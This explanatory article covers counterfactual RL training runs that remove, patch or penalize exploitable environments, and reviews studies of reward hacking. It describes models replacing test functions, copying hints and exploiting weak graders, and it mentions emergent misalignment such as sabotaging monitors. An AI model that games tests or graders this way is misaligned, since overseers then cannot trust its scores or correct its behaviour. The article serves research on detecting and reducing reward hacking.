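# Counterfactual training runs that remove or patch exploitable environments

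## What a counterfactual training run is

A counterfactual training run repeats an earlier training run, changing only how it handles one or more exploitable tasks. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a score, and shifts toward whatever scored well. Some tasks have flaws that let the model score well without doing the work. If the finished model misbehaves, a flawed task may be the cause. The direct way to test this is to train the model again with that task removed, fixed, or policed for exploits, and see whether the misbehavior falls.

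Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use such training tasks. The interviewees consistently described robustness against this kind of exploitation as the most important mark of quality.

### One coding task

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The model writes eight programs, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test in a set and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make programs like the passing ones more likely.

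An *environment* is a training task together with its setting, tools and grader. The *grader* is the program or model that turns an attempt into a reward. When it checks correctness automatically, as the tests do here, people also call it a verifier. Barber and Denain note that some people reserve "task" for the prompt and grader, and "environment" for the software around them.

A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with one another. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) gives a plain account of it. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group's rewards have mean $\mu_r$ and standard deviation $\sigma_r$, then the push on that attempt is

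$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive value makes the attempt more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely. If all eight programs earn the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the group teaches nothing.

The task might run its tests through a function called `run_tests()` that a program can replace by defining its own function with the same name. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) trained a small model on programming problems with this flaw. A *loophole* is any flaw that lets an attempt earn reward without doing the task as intended, and *reward hacking* is earning reward through a loophole. A program that replaces the tests earns a reward of 1, the same as a program that solves the problem,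 so under the formula, training reinforces both equally.

Loopholes need not involve the grader's code. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three reappearing targets forever, and it outscored human players by about 20 percent on average without finishing the race. *Reward tampering* is a narrower term for changing the mechanism that computes or records the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition, which excludes gaming a badly chosen reward. Replacing run_tests() therefore counts as reward tampering, but circling the lagoon does not. A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the grader accepts and rewards. For example, a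 program that reads as an honest attempt may pass three weak tests but fail whenever the list contains duplicates.

### The effect of one environment

Let $E$ be the full set of training environments, $e$ one environment in it, and $M$ some measure of misbehavior after training, such as the share of new coding tasks on which the model interferes with the tests. Write $E^{*}_{e}$ for the same set with $e$'s loophole closed. The effect of the loophole is

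$$\text{effect}(e) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid \text{train on } E] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid \text{train on } E^{*}_{e}]$$

The formula takes its form from research on training data attribution, which studies how a model would have differed if some of its data had been missing. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) define the influence of an example as the measurement with the example in the data minus the measurement without it. They point out that training is random, so the same data can yield different models, and the sensible comparison is between two distributions of outcomes. The formula therefore uses expectations over *seeds*, the random starting conditions of a run. In the experiments of Wong and colleagues, the seed mainly sets the order of the training data.

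Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that removing some training examples can greatly change the spread of outcomes across runs while barely changing the mean. This matters for hacking because a run may find a loophole and exploit it constantly, or never find it. A mean hacking rate of 30% could come from ten runs that each hack sometimes, or from three that always hack and seven that never do, so the share of runs that hack is worth reporting alongside the mean.

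The effect also depends on what else is in $E$. If ten environments share the same loophole, closing it in one may change nothing, because the model learns the trick from the other nine. That result wouldn't show that the patched environment was harmless, since it might have been enough to teach the trick by itself. In this case, it makes sense to change all ten together.

### Why one run does not answer the question

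If hacking and misbehavior rise together during a single training run, this may suggest that one causes the other, but it does not establish it. Many other things change during training, including the model's skill, the length of its answers and its drift from the starting model.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, show how this can mislead. At the UK AI Security Institute, they trained open models on hackable programming problems and tracked both quantities in one of their most misaligned models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo. They also trained a *no-hack baseline*, a model given the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes disabled. The baseline also became slightly more misaligned, so the increase due to hacking was less clearly significant than it appeared from the hacking model's scores alone.

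A trend across the whole training mix is even harder to trace to one environment. OpenAI reported on its alignment research site that o3 and later models reasoned more and more about how they were being graded or overseen as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on. Because this happened across diverse environments, the pattern does not show which environment to repair.

The second run is needed because deleting the hacked attempts from the first run's logs and recomputing the updates can give the wrong answer. Something like this is reasonable for a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model generates its own data. As Rege (2026) explains, an attempt changes the model, and the changed model then makes different attempts. A model that never earned reward for replacing the tests would, two hundred steps later, be writing programs that appear nowhere in the log. Rege's *Data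 Attribution in Adaptive Learning* proves that replaying the log cannot in general recover the effect of rerunning, and gives an example in which the two have opposite signs. Logs do suffice in a narrow class of problems where the learner affects later data only through choices with known probabilities. The paper considers a single recorded interaction, but an environment contributes thousands of them, so the difficulty should be at least as serious here.

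### Dropping, patching and penalizing

There are three usual ways to change the treatment of $e$, and they estimate different things.

*Dropping* removes the whole environment. The model loses access to the loophole, but also misses everything it would have learned from solving the task properly, and the mix of remaining tasks changes. Dropping therefore estimates the overall effect of including the environment.

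*Patching* keeps the task, closes the known loophole and changes only what earns reward. It comes closest to the formula above. A patch can still have unintended effects, since a stricter grader may reject correct programs that the old one accepted.

*Penalizing* leaves the loophole open but lowers the reward for using it. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying reward hacking, subtracts a flat amount from the reward whenever it detects a hack. This method depends on an accurate detector, because missed hacks still earn full reward and false alarms reduce the reward for honest work. Even with a perfect detector, penalizing does more than removing the loophole would, because it actively trains the model not to hack.

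The GRPO formula makes the difference visible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of the eight programs is correct, one replaces the tests and six simply fail. A penalized hack earns −1, and the detector makes no mistakes. The pushes are then:

| Attempt | Loophole open | Patched | Penalized | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | +1.73 | +2.65 | +2.00 | none |
| Program that replaces the tests | +1.73 | −0.38 | −2.00 | none |
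| Each failing program | −0.58 | −0.38 | 0.00 | none |

Patching turns the hack into one more failure, which training discourages as mildly as the others, while penalizing directs all of the negative push at the hack. If misbehavior falls further after penalizing than after patching, the extra drop therefore measures the effect of training against hacking and shouldn't be attributed to the loophole. A related treatment, *screening*, leaves flagged attempts out of the update, so training neither directly encourages nor directly discourages the hack.

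Dropping and patching can also give different results for the final model. In an example with invented numbers, a developer trains on 100 coding environments, and the finished model interferes with the tests on 12% of new tasks. Retraining with environment $e$ patched lowers the rate to 4%, while retraining with $e$ dropped lowers it to 9%. The estimated effect of the loophole, measured by patching, is therefore 8 percentage points, while the estimated effect of the whole environment, measured by dropping, is 3.

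Both figures can be right. Suppose $e$ is one of the easier tasks in the set. Without it the model faces a harder mix, succeeds less often by honest work, and turns more often to lesser loopholes elsewhere. (The mechanism is not far-fetched: Wong and colleagues found that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking.) The honest part of $e$ was holding misbehavior down by 5 points while its loophole pushed it up by 8, and dropping reports only the net:

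$$\underbrace{12 - 9}_{\text{dropping}} = \underbrace{(12 - 4)}_{\text{loophole}} + \underbrace{(4 - 9)}_{\text{honest task}}$$

A developer who tried only dropping $e$ would conclude that it hardly matters. If the figure after dropping it were 14% instead of 9%, $e$ would even look protective, although its loophole would be doing just as much harm.

### What has to stay the same

The quality of the comparison depends on how closely its *arms*, the conditions being compared, match. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) matches them closely. Both arms start from the same model and train on the same 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, with the same prompts, seeds and optimizer settings. One arm is rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of roughly a hundred. Both arms then undergo the same evaluation.

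Dropping $e$ makes this kind of matching awkward. The researcher must either replace it with more attempts at other tasks, which changes how much the model practices those tasks, or leave it out without a replacement, which shortens the training. A careful researcher reports which option they chose. Patching causes a smaller version of the problem. An honest solution may take more text than a hack, so two arms with the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute.

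Seeds need matching as well as repeating. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on data attribution, tested its method by retraining a small language model with single examples left out. For each of 50 seeds it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, 2,550 runs in all, and within a seed every run shared its initial weights and the order of its data. Differences between paired runs then owe less to luck. Pairing helps less in reinforcement learning, because once two models differ at all, the same random numbers produce different attempts, so there is still no substitute for several seeds per arm. (Doing this with a large model is expensive.)

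Researchers can save some work by branching from a *checkpoint*, a saved state of the model from which training can resume. The two arms then have the same training up to the checkpoint and differ only afterward. But if the model had already learned the hack by then, the comparison estimates the effect of closing the loophole late rather than the effect of never having had it.

It also helps to include the model from before training. Wong and colleagues compare their treatments with three references: the starting model, a model trained without the loophole, and a model trained with the loophole and no countermeasure. The difference between the two trained references is the effect of the loophole, and the difference between the starting model and the one trained without the loophole is the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

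### Hackable, hacked, and what to measure afterward

Models do not always hack the environments they could hack. Golechha and colleagues taught several models about certain hacks by *synthetic document finetuning*, which meant training them on invented documents that describe the hacks, and then put them through the same hackable environments. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models did. In *Countdown-Code*, removing the examples of hacking from an earlier stage of training kept hacking near zero throughout an otherwise identical run of reinforcement learning. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks.

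If the model never used the loophole, closing it should change little, and a null result doesn't show what effect training would have had if the model had exploited it. An audit before training can find flaws. Zhang, for example, samples programs from the untrained model and flags those that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones. The experiment also needs a separate record of which wrong programs earned reward during training.

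The outcome $M$ closest to training is hacking on the same task, or on other tasks with the same loophole. The evaluation must leave the loophole open for every arm, because a model that learned to replace the tests can't do so if the evaluation prevents it. The effect can be very large. In one coding experiment, a model hacked about 79% of the time after training with the loophole and about 0% after training without it.

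Models differ in whether they also hack new tasks through loopholes absent from training. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on one set of exploits and tested them on others. The GPT-OSS models hacked more on the unfamiliar exploits, whereas the Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to hack.

The remaining outcome is wider misbehavior that earns no reward, such as framing a colleague or disrupting a monitoring system. When such broad misconduct appears after training on a narrow bad behavior, researchers call it *emergent misalignment*. Wider misbehavior and hacking on new tasks together make up *downstream misbehavior*, the unwanted conduct that researchers measure after training, on tasks outside the training set. Each outcome has to be measured separately, because a patch that stops the hack on one task may not change how the model behaves elsewhere.

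## What theory says removing a loophole should change

Closing a loophole stops the model from earning reward through it. How much this reduces hacking, and whether it changes anything on other tasks, depends on what training does with false positives, for which there are two accounts. In the filter account, reinforcement learning discards the answers the grader rejects and keeps the rest in the same relative proportions as in the base model (the model before this training). In the sharing account, tasks affect one another because they share one set of parameters, so training can multiply a hack or nearly eliminate it.

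### The filter account

Developers often penalize a model during training for drifting from the base model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as they come apart. Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the base model's probability. Training then tries to maximize

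$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how heavily drift counts. The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as a prior and the reward as evidence that updates it.

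Suppose the grader gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The formula then multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, whether the answer is right or wrong. The factor cancels when one accepted answer is compared with another:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{accepted wrong})}{\pi^*(\text{right})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{accepted wrong}) \, e^{1/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{right}) \, e^{1/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{accepted wrong})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{right})}$$

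Take a base model that is right 30% of the time, wrong but accepted 10% of the time, and rejected the other 60%. The formula gives these results, with the loophole open and with it patched:

| $\beta$ | Open: right | Open: wrong but accepted | Patched: right | Patched: the same wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 48% | 16% | 54% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 76% | 3% |
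| 0.2 | 74% | 25% | 98% | 0.2% |
| Approaching 0 | 75% | 25% | 100% | 0% |

As the penalty approaches zero, training eliminates the rejected answers and leaves right answers and exploits at their initial ratio of three to one. With the loophole patched, only right answers remain, so the patch raises accuracy by 25 points. When $\beta$ is 1, it raises accuracy by about 6 points.

Hacking rises from 10% of answers to 25% in this example even though training does not favor hacks. A rising hack rate therefore doesn't prove that training favors hacking over honest work. Pooling answers across prompts can also mislead. Suppose a model passes an easy prompt 80% of the time, always honestly, and a hard prompt 10% of the time, half of it by hacking. Hacks make up 5 of every 90 accepted answers, or about 6%. After pure filtering, the model passes both prompts every time but still hacks on half its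 answers to the hard one, so the pooled share rises to 25%. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, avoid this problem with the *hack fraction*, which is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, computed for each prompt and then averaged. Pure filtering does not change it.

All of this depends on the penalty, because without it a model that is always right, a model that always hacks, and any mixture of the two all earn the maximum reward. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the filtered model is the closest to the base model among all those that the grader always accepts, and that the penalty singles it out only in a limiting sense. Developers often train with a small penalty or none, so the mixture depends partly on the path training takes. Even on a single prompt, plain gradient steps favor whichever accepted answer is already more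 common. In the example above, right answers start at 30% and hacks at 10%, so right answers would tend to pull ahead and leave less than 25% hacking.

### How one prompt changes another

Having many prompts causes the larger departure from the filter. Li and colleagues define the *universality* of a wrong answer as the fraction of prompts on which the grader accepts it. By analogy, replacing `run_tests()` has high universality in a set of coding tasks that all allow it, while a faulty program that passes one task's three weak tests has very low universality.

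Suppose the model gives some wrong answer $h$ with the same probability $p$ on each of $N$ prompts, and the grader accepts a fraction $V$ of the model's answers overall. Training compares each reward with the average, $V$, as in the GRPO formula. The answer $h$ earns 1 on prompts where the grader accepts it, so training pushes it up by $1 - V$, and 0 on prompts where the grader rejects it, so training pushes it down by $V$. Each push is weighted by $p$, because training can only reward or discourage an answer when the model produces it.

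If the same parameters produce $h$ on every prompt, these pushes add up. With universality $u$, the total is

$$pN\,[\,u(1-V) - (1-u)V\,] = pN(u - V)$$

Training reinforces a hack when its universality (the share of prompts it works on) exceeds the model's pass rate. With 64 prompts and a pass rate of 0.5, a wrong answer that works on 48 prompts gets a net push of $+16p$, while one that works on 8 gets $-24p$. Once the pass rate reaches 0.9, the answer that works on 48 prompts gets $-9.6p$, so training may amplify a hack early on and suppress it later.

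Li and colleagues call the contribution from other prompts the cross-prompt term. Their full version drops the assumption that all prompts count equally, and weights each one by how likely the model is to give $h$ there and by how closely the parameter updates for the two prompts align. What matters is then the weighted share of the model's own mistakes that falls on prompts where they pay. The number of different wrong answers that the grader accepts doesn't enter the condition at all. (This is only one part of the drift, and Li and colleagues found other parts about as large. Its sign matched the exact cross-prompt drift in 93% of averages over experimental conditions but only 70% of individual prompts.)

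### The multiplication experiment

Li and colleagues tested the mechanism on a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every answer. The 64 prompts ask for products of two digits from 2 to 9, and the answer can be any of the 100 two-digit strings. They first trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on multiplication, with some demonstrations of the hacks mixed in. This base model was right 44% of the time and had a hack fraction of 0.128. The grader then accepted the right answer and one wrong answer on each prompt. They varied only how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, so the grader's false-positive rate stayed fixed.

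Over ten seeds, the final hack fraction averaged 0.025 when each wrong answer worked on just one prompt, with true accuracy at 97.4%. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64 prompts, the hack fraction averaged 0.160 and true accuracy was 84.0%. The evidence that training reduced hacking in the first case is stronger than the evidence that it increased hacking in the second, because the ten runs with the shared answer ended anywhere between 0.02 and 0.56, and without the highest of them the average would fall below the base model's hack fraction.

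The direction of the effect also depends on the step size (how far each update moves the parameters). At the next larger step size, the fully shared hack grew in all ten runs, by 0.600 on average, while hacks that worked on one prompt still shrank. At the two largest step sizes, even the one-prompt hacks grew in every run. At every step size where training converged, hacking ended higher when universality was high than when it was low.

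To test whether the link between universality and hacking came from prompts sharing a transformer, Li and colleagues trained a separate copy on each prompt, all starting from the same checkpoint. The link nearly disappeared. Each doubling of the number of prompts that shared a wrong answer raised the hack fraction by 0.021 in the ordinary model and by 0.002 in the separate copies, which is within error of zero. When one wrong answer worked on every prompt, the copies still reached 95.9% accuracy.

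A KL penalty made the shared model behave more like the filter. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the hack fraction for one-prompt loopholes returned to its starting level, as the filter account predicts, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In this case the penalty preserved hacks that training would otherwise have removed.

In another control, which resembles a small counterfactual run, Li and colleagues fixed one base model per seed and changed only the prompts on which the grader accepted a particular wrong answer. The base model gave that answer at similar rates on all prompts. In one version, the grader accepted the wrong answer on some prompts and only correct answers on the rest, as it would after a patch. The shared model tended to suppress the wrong answer whenever the grader rejected it on at least some prompts, but training with the larger step size strongly amplified it when the grader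 accepted it on every prompt. This suggests that patching some tasks can reduce hacking on tasks that still have the loophole, at least when the model is equally prone to the hack on all of them.

The choice of which errors to repair also matters. In another test, the base model had learned one wrong answer that the grader accepted on all 64 prompts and 64 others that it accepted on one prompt each. One patch removed the universal answer and another removed all the one-prompt answers, so each eliminated 64 pairs of prompt and accepted wrong answer. At the smaller step size, accuracy reached 98.7% with the universal answer removed and 90.9% with the others removed. At the larger step size, the gap was 38 points (95% interval 22 to 55). The grader's reward was above 97% under both patches, so a developer could not have seen the difference from the training scores.

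Parameter sharing explains only part of that gap. A control policy with separate parameters for each prompt still showed a gap of 6 points, because the base model was already more prone to the universal answer. If the two effects add, sharing accounts for about 32 of the 38 points at the larger step size but only 2 of the 8 at the smaller one, where its effect could be zero.

These results come from a tiny model with two-token answers and planted hacks, and nobody has measured universality in a real training set for a language model. Li and colleagues suggest that universality may explain why earlier studies disagree. The false positives in Zhang's comparison of weak and repaired tests are specific to each task, whereas the hack in *Countdown-Code* edits the test file and works on every task.

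### When hacking grows, and what can reverse it

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out a more general condition for hacking to grow. They assume that the grader accepts every right answer, and that training follows the exact gradient of the reward. They divide answers into right answers $G$, hacks $H$ and rejected answers $N$, and write $q$ for the share of accepted answers that are hacks. For each group, $\bar{s}$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the group's log-probability fastest. The share $q$ grows exactly when

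$$\underbrace{(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G) \cdot (\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q \, \|\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}} > 0$$

*Leakage* measures whether learning to give right answers rather than rejected ones also favors hacks over right answers. Suppose most rejected programs crash before printing anything. An update that teaches the model to print output helps honest solutions but might help hacks more, which would make leakage positive. Leakage can also be negative, which slows hacking. *Hack bias* is never negative. It arises because hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to how common they already are, so hacking can speed up its own growth.

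The proportion of right answers can rise even as hacks make up a growing share of accepted answers, if the grader accepts more answers overall. Suppose the grader accepts 40% of answers and a quarter of those are hacks, so 30% of all answers are right. If acceptance rises to 44%, that 30% falls only if the hacked share rises by more than about 7 points. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of simple decision problems, accuracy improved when hacks began as 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they began at 30%, and declined throughout when they began at 50%.

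They then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right ending but the wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from demonstrations that were 30% right answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. If training had only filtered out rejected answers, roughly half of the accepted answers would have been right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were right, far below what the filter account predicts. The sharing account would predict amplification here, since the same trick worked on every prompt.

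Moya and colleagues also prove that, in general, one cannot detect hacks from the training record alone. The record of prompts, answers and rewards can be identical whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. For the same reason, no method that uses only this record is guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing right answers. Any remedy needs outside information about correctness, which a patch supplies by changing the grader.

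Their own remedy, which is closer to penalizing hacks than to patching the loophole, uses audits to check whether accepted answers are really right. At each step, it adds an update that lowers the probability of the hacks found by audit, after removing any part of that update that would change how fast acceptance grows. Acceptance then rises at its usual pace, so the probability taken from hacks goes to right answers. Hacks become rarer if the correction is stronger than the reward's push toward them. The proof requires audits to cover all the hacks, but in the experiment 95.2% of answers were right when audits covered a quarter of accepted answers, compared with 97.2% when they covered all of them.

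### Random and persistent errors

Random and persistent grading errors affect reinforcement learning differently, which explains most of the apparent conflict between concerns about loopholes and findings that reinforcement learning tolerates a bad grader. If a grader errs at random, a wrong answer that earned reward once will probably fail the next time, so the model doesn't learn to repeat it. A persistent error rewards the same kind of wrong answer every time, so the model can learn to produce it.

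*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes the case where the grader's errors are random. Let $J$ be the rate at which the grader accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The theory predicts that the model improves whenever $J$ is above zero, and that noise then affects how fast it learns but not its final performance. Rad, Filom and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and flipped rewards at random. Accuracy started at about 13% and reached 20.8% with a clean grader. With $J$ at 0.3, it reached 16.0% if all the errors were rejections of right answers, and 14.6% if all were acceptances of wrong ones. It barely changed with $J$ at zero, and fell to 0.16% with $J$ at −0.1. The runs were too short to test whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up.

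In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups inverted, the average score on held-out Python problems stayed within one point of clean training, though at one of the tested rates the uncertainty allows a loss of more than four points. They drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, which they state does not model a grader's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter model that guessed whether each test would pass, the score peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.900 with real tests, then fell while the reward from the judging model kept rising. This was a single run, but it looks much more like exploitation than noise.

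Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted persistent errors in a grader for arithmetic problems, so that it accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy stalled. When the word was "python", the model began writing code and inventing the output, and its accuracy collapsed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the accuracy as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean grader.

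The outcome depended largely on how often the model already used the rewarded phrase and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Phrases that were both rare and associated with bad answers disappeared, so a persistent grading error does no harm if the model never learns to use it. The error rate before training predicted the outcome poorly. A grader that accepted answers slightly too high or too low did less damage than one that accepted errors on only one side, even though the one-sided grader made fewer mistakes.

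Persistently rejecting correct answers was usually less harmful. When the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. So a patch that is too strict may slow learning, but the model can often find another way to answer correctly that the grader accepts, unless the patched grader rejects everything in some domain.

Gupta and Joshi note that random errors can also lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and that some models tolerate them better than others. They also point out that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence for the general pattern is narrow.

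### Predictions for a patched run

Both accounts predict that hacking on the patched task will fall. The filter account also predicts by how much, and a developer can estimate the figure without training anything by sampling answers from the base model and finding the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In a run with a weak KL penalty, the patch should remove about that much hacking. If the hacking rate in the unpatched run is far higher than that share, training has amplified the hack and the filter account is wrong for that environment.

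The two accounts make different predictions about other tasks. The filter formula applies to each prompt separately, so it has no mechanism by which a patch on one prompt could change behavior on another, but the sharing account does. For example, if there are 64 prompts, the pass rate is 0.5 and a hack works on 40 of them, the net push toward hacking is $40 \times 0.5 - 24 \times 0.5 = 8$, in units of $p$, and hacking grows. Patching ten of the 40 changes the push to $30 \times 0.5 - 34 \times 0.5 = -2$. If the pass rate stays about the same, hacking should then shrink even on the 30 prompts where it still works. Patching a hack that works on only one prompt should have little effect on other prompts.

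The same arithmetic implies that patching should work better than dropping. Dropping the ten prompts instead leaves a push of $30 \times 0.5 - 24 \times 0.5 = 3$, and hacking continues to grow. Dropping a prompt only removes the reward for hacking it, while patching it also discourages the hack whenever the model tries it there. Patching's advantage grows with the pass rate, because each patched prompt removes 1 from the total and each dropped prompt removes only $1 - V$.

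This spillover occurs only if the hack conflicts with answering correctly on the patched tasks. Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed grader with a perfect one on some training steps. In the milder cases, accuracy recovered even when they used the perfect grader on only one step in ten, but preventing a collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the model still produced the rewarded phrase, because it had learned to combine the phrase with correct reasoning and so lost no reward under the perfect grader. A partly patched run could therefore restore accuracy without removing the hack.

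## Training the same model against weak and repaired graders

### How often tests accept wrong code

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them for passing a software project's tests, but those tests can accept wrong solutions. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reported that 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks in two public collections accepted at least one wrong solution. The collections were SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and R2E-Gym, a training set. Because such an audit doesn't measure how the tests affect a model, Rajan proposed training on repaired and unrepaired versions of the broken tasks, with equal compute, and comparing the results.

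Rajan has since revised the figures. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code changes meant to pass a task's tests without solving the task. A later version of the audit runs each passing change alongside the reference fix (the correct solution that comes with the task) and counts the change only if the two behave differently. This removed three of the 14 tasks that had looked exploitable, because their supposed exploits were the correct fix, and lowered the rate on SWE-bench Verified from 28.6% to 22.4% of 49 tasks. Only 16 R2E-Gym tasks gave a usable result, and between 2 and 4 of them accept a wrong solution. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the attacker, the SWE-bench figure rises to 57.8%, so the rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

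These attackers were looking for exploits, and they saw part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Real training data contains fewer wrong fixes. Rajan examined 873 attempts from the training data of the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B that passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, compared with 5.4% of attempts released with R2E-Gym and 2.3% of a sample from a third set. One of the wrong fixes recognized the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table.

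Such tasks are hard to repair. When Rajan had a language model write stricter tests, 61.9% of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected the reference fix. In a separate run, a model judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired by new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Relying on that judge would have left most of the loopholes open in an experiment's "repaired" arm.

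### Two test suites for the same tasks

Zhang ran the experiment Rajan had proposed, but on simpler tasks and with existing stricter tests. The tasks are short Python problems from a collection called MBPP, and the stricter tests come from its extension, MBPP+. The arms differ only in which tests determine the reward. In the repaired arm, the MBPP+ tests replace the originals instead of adding to them, so this is a swap of graders more than a patch. That makes little practical difference, since only 1.25% of the attempts rewarded in that arm would have failed the original tests.

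In the main experiment, Zhang trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder for 400 steps, with five seeds per arm and no KL penalty. Zhang then repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang preregistered the main tests, fixing the questions, measures and thresholds before seeing the results. Results of those tests are *confirmatory*. Analyses that Zhang labels *exploratory* carry less weight, because a researcher who can choose among many analyses will sometimes find a pattern by chance.

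The primary confirmatory question was whether training on the weak tests reduces the model's ability on new tasks. Zhang decided in advance that a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points would count as small. On 292 tasks absent from training, all scored with the stricter tests, the Qwen model from the repaired arm scored 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point threshold.

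However, the margin is large compared with the gains from training. Both arms improved on the starting model by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on a second benchmark, HumanEval+. The average gain was roughly 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of it. The experiment rules out a large loss in absolute terms but can't show that the weak tests did no harm. Zhang notes that it couldn't reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

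Another confirmatory test asked whether a cheap check before training could predict which tasks would reward wrong programs. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and computed

$$\text{leakiness} = \frac{\text{programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones}}{\text{programs that pass the original tests}}$$

If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the task's leakiness is 0.4. This *static audit* ranked the tasks in nearly the same order as the false positives that later earned reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation barely changed when Zhang controlled for task difficulty. On tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of the attempts that earned reward were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Both results held in the other two model families:

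| Measure | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of static audit with false positives in training | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra share of false positives on leaky tasks | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Share of false positives that were verified wrong code | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Lead of repaired arm on leaky held-out tasks | Exploratory | +1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but uncertain |

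The last row shows why subgroup results should be treated with caution. In the Qwen runs, training against the repaired grader seemed to help on new leaky tasks, but five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference, and the difference had the opposite sign in the DeepSeek runs.

### Where the wrong programs came from

A program that fails the stricter tests is not necessarily wrong, since those tests contain mistakes too. Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 false positives that had earned reward in the Qwen runs. Of these, 47.57% were verified as genuinely wrong code, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. The interval is wide because a few tasks produced many of the cases. In most of the others the fault lay elsewhere, for example in an extra test that rejected correct code or used an input the task didn't allow. Zhang's first set of rules had put the share at 68.84%, and it fell as the rules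 excused more failures. (The Llama figure in the table is the least carefully checked of the three.)

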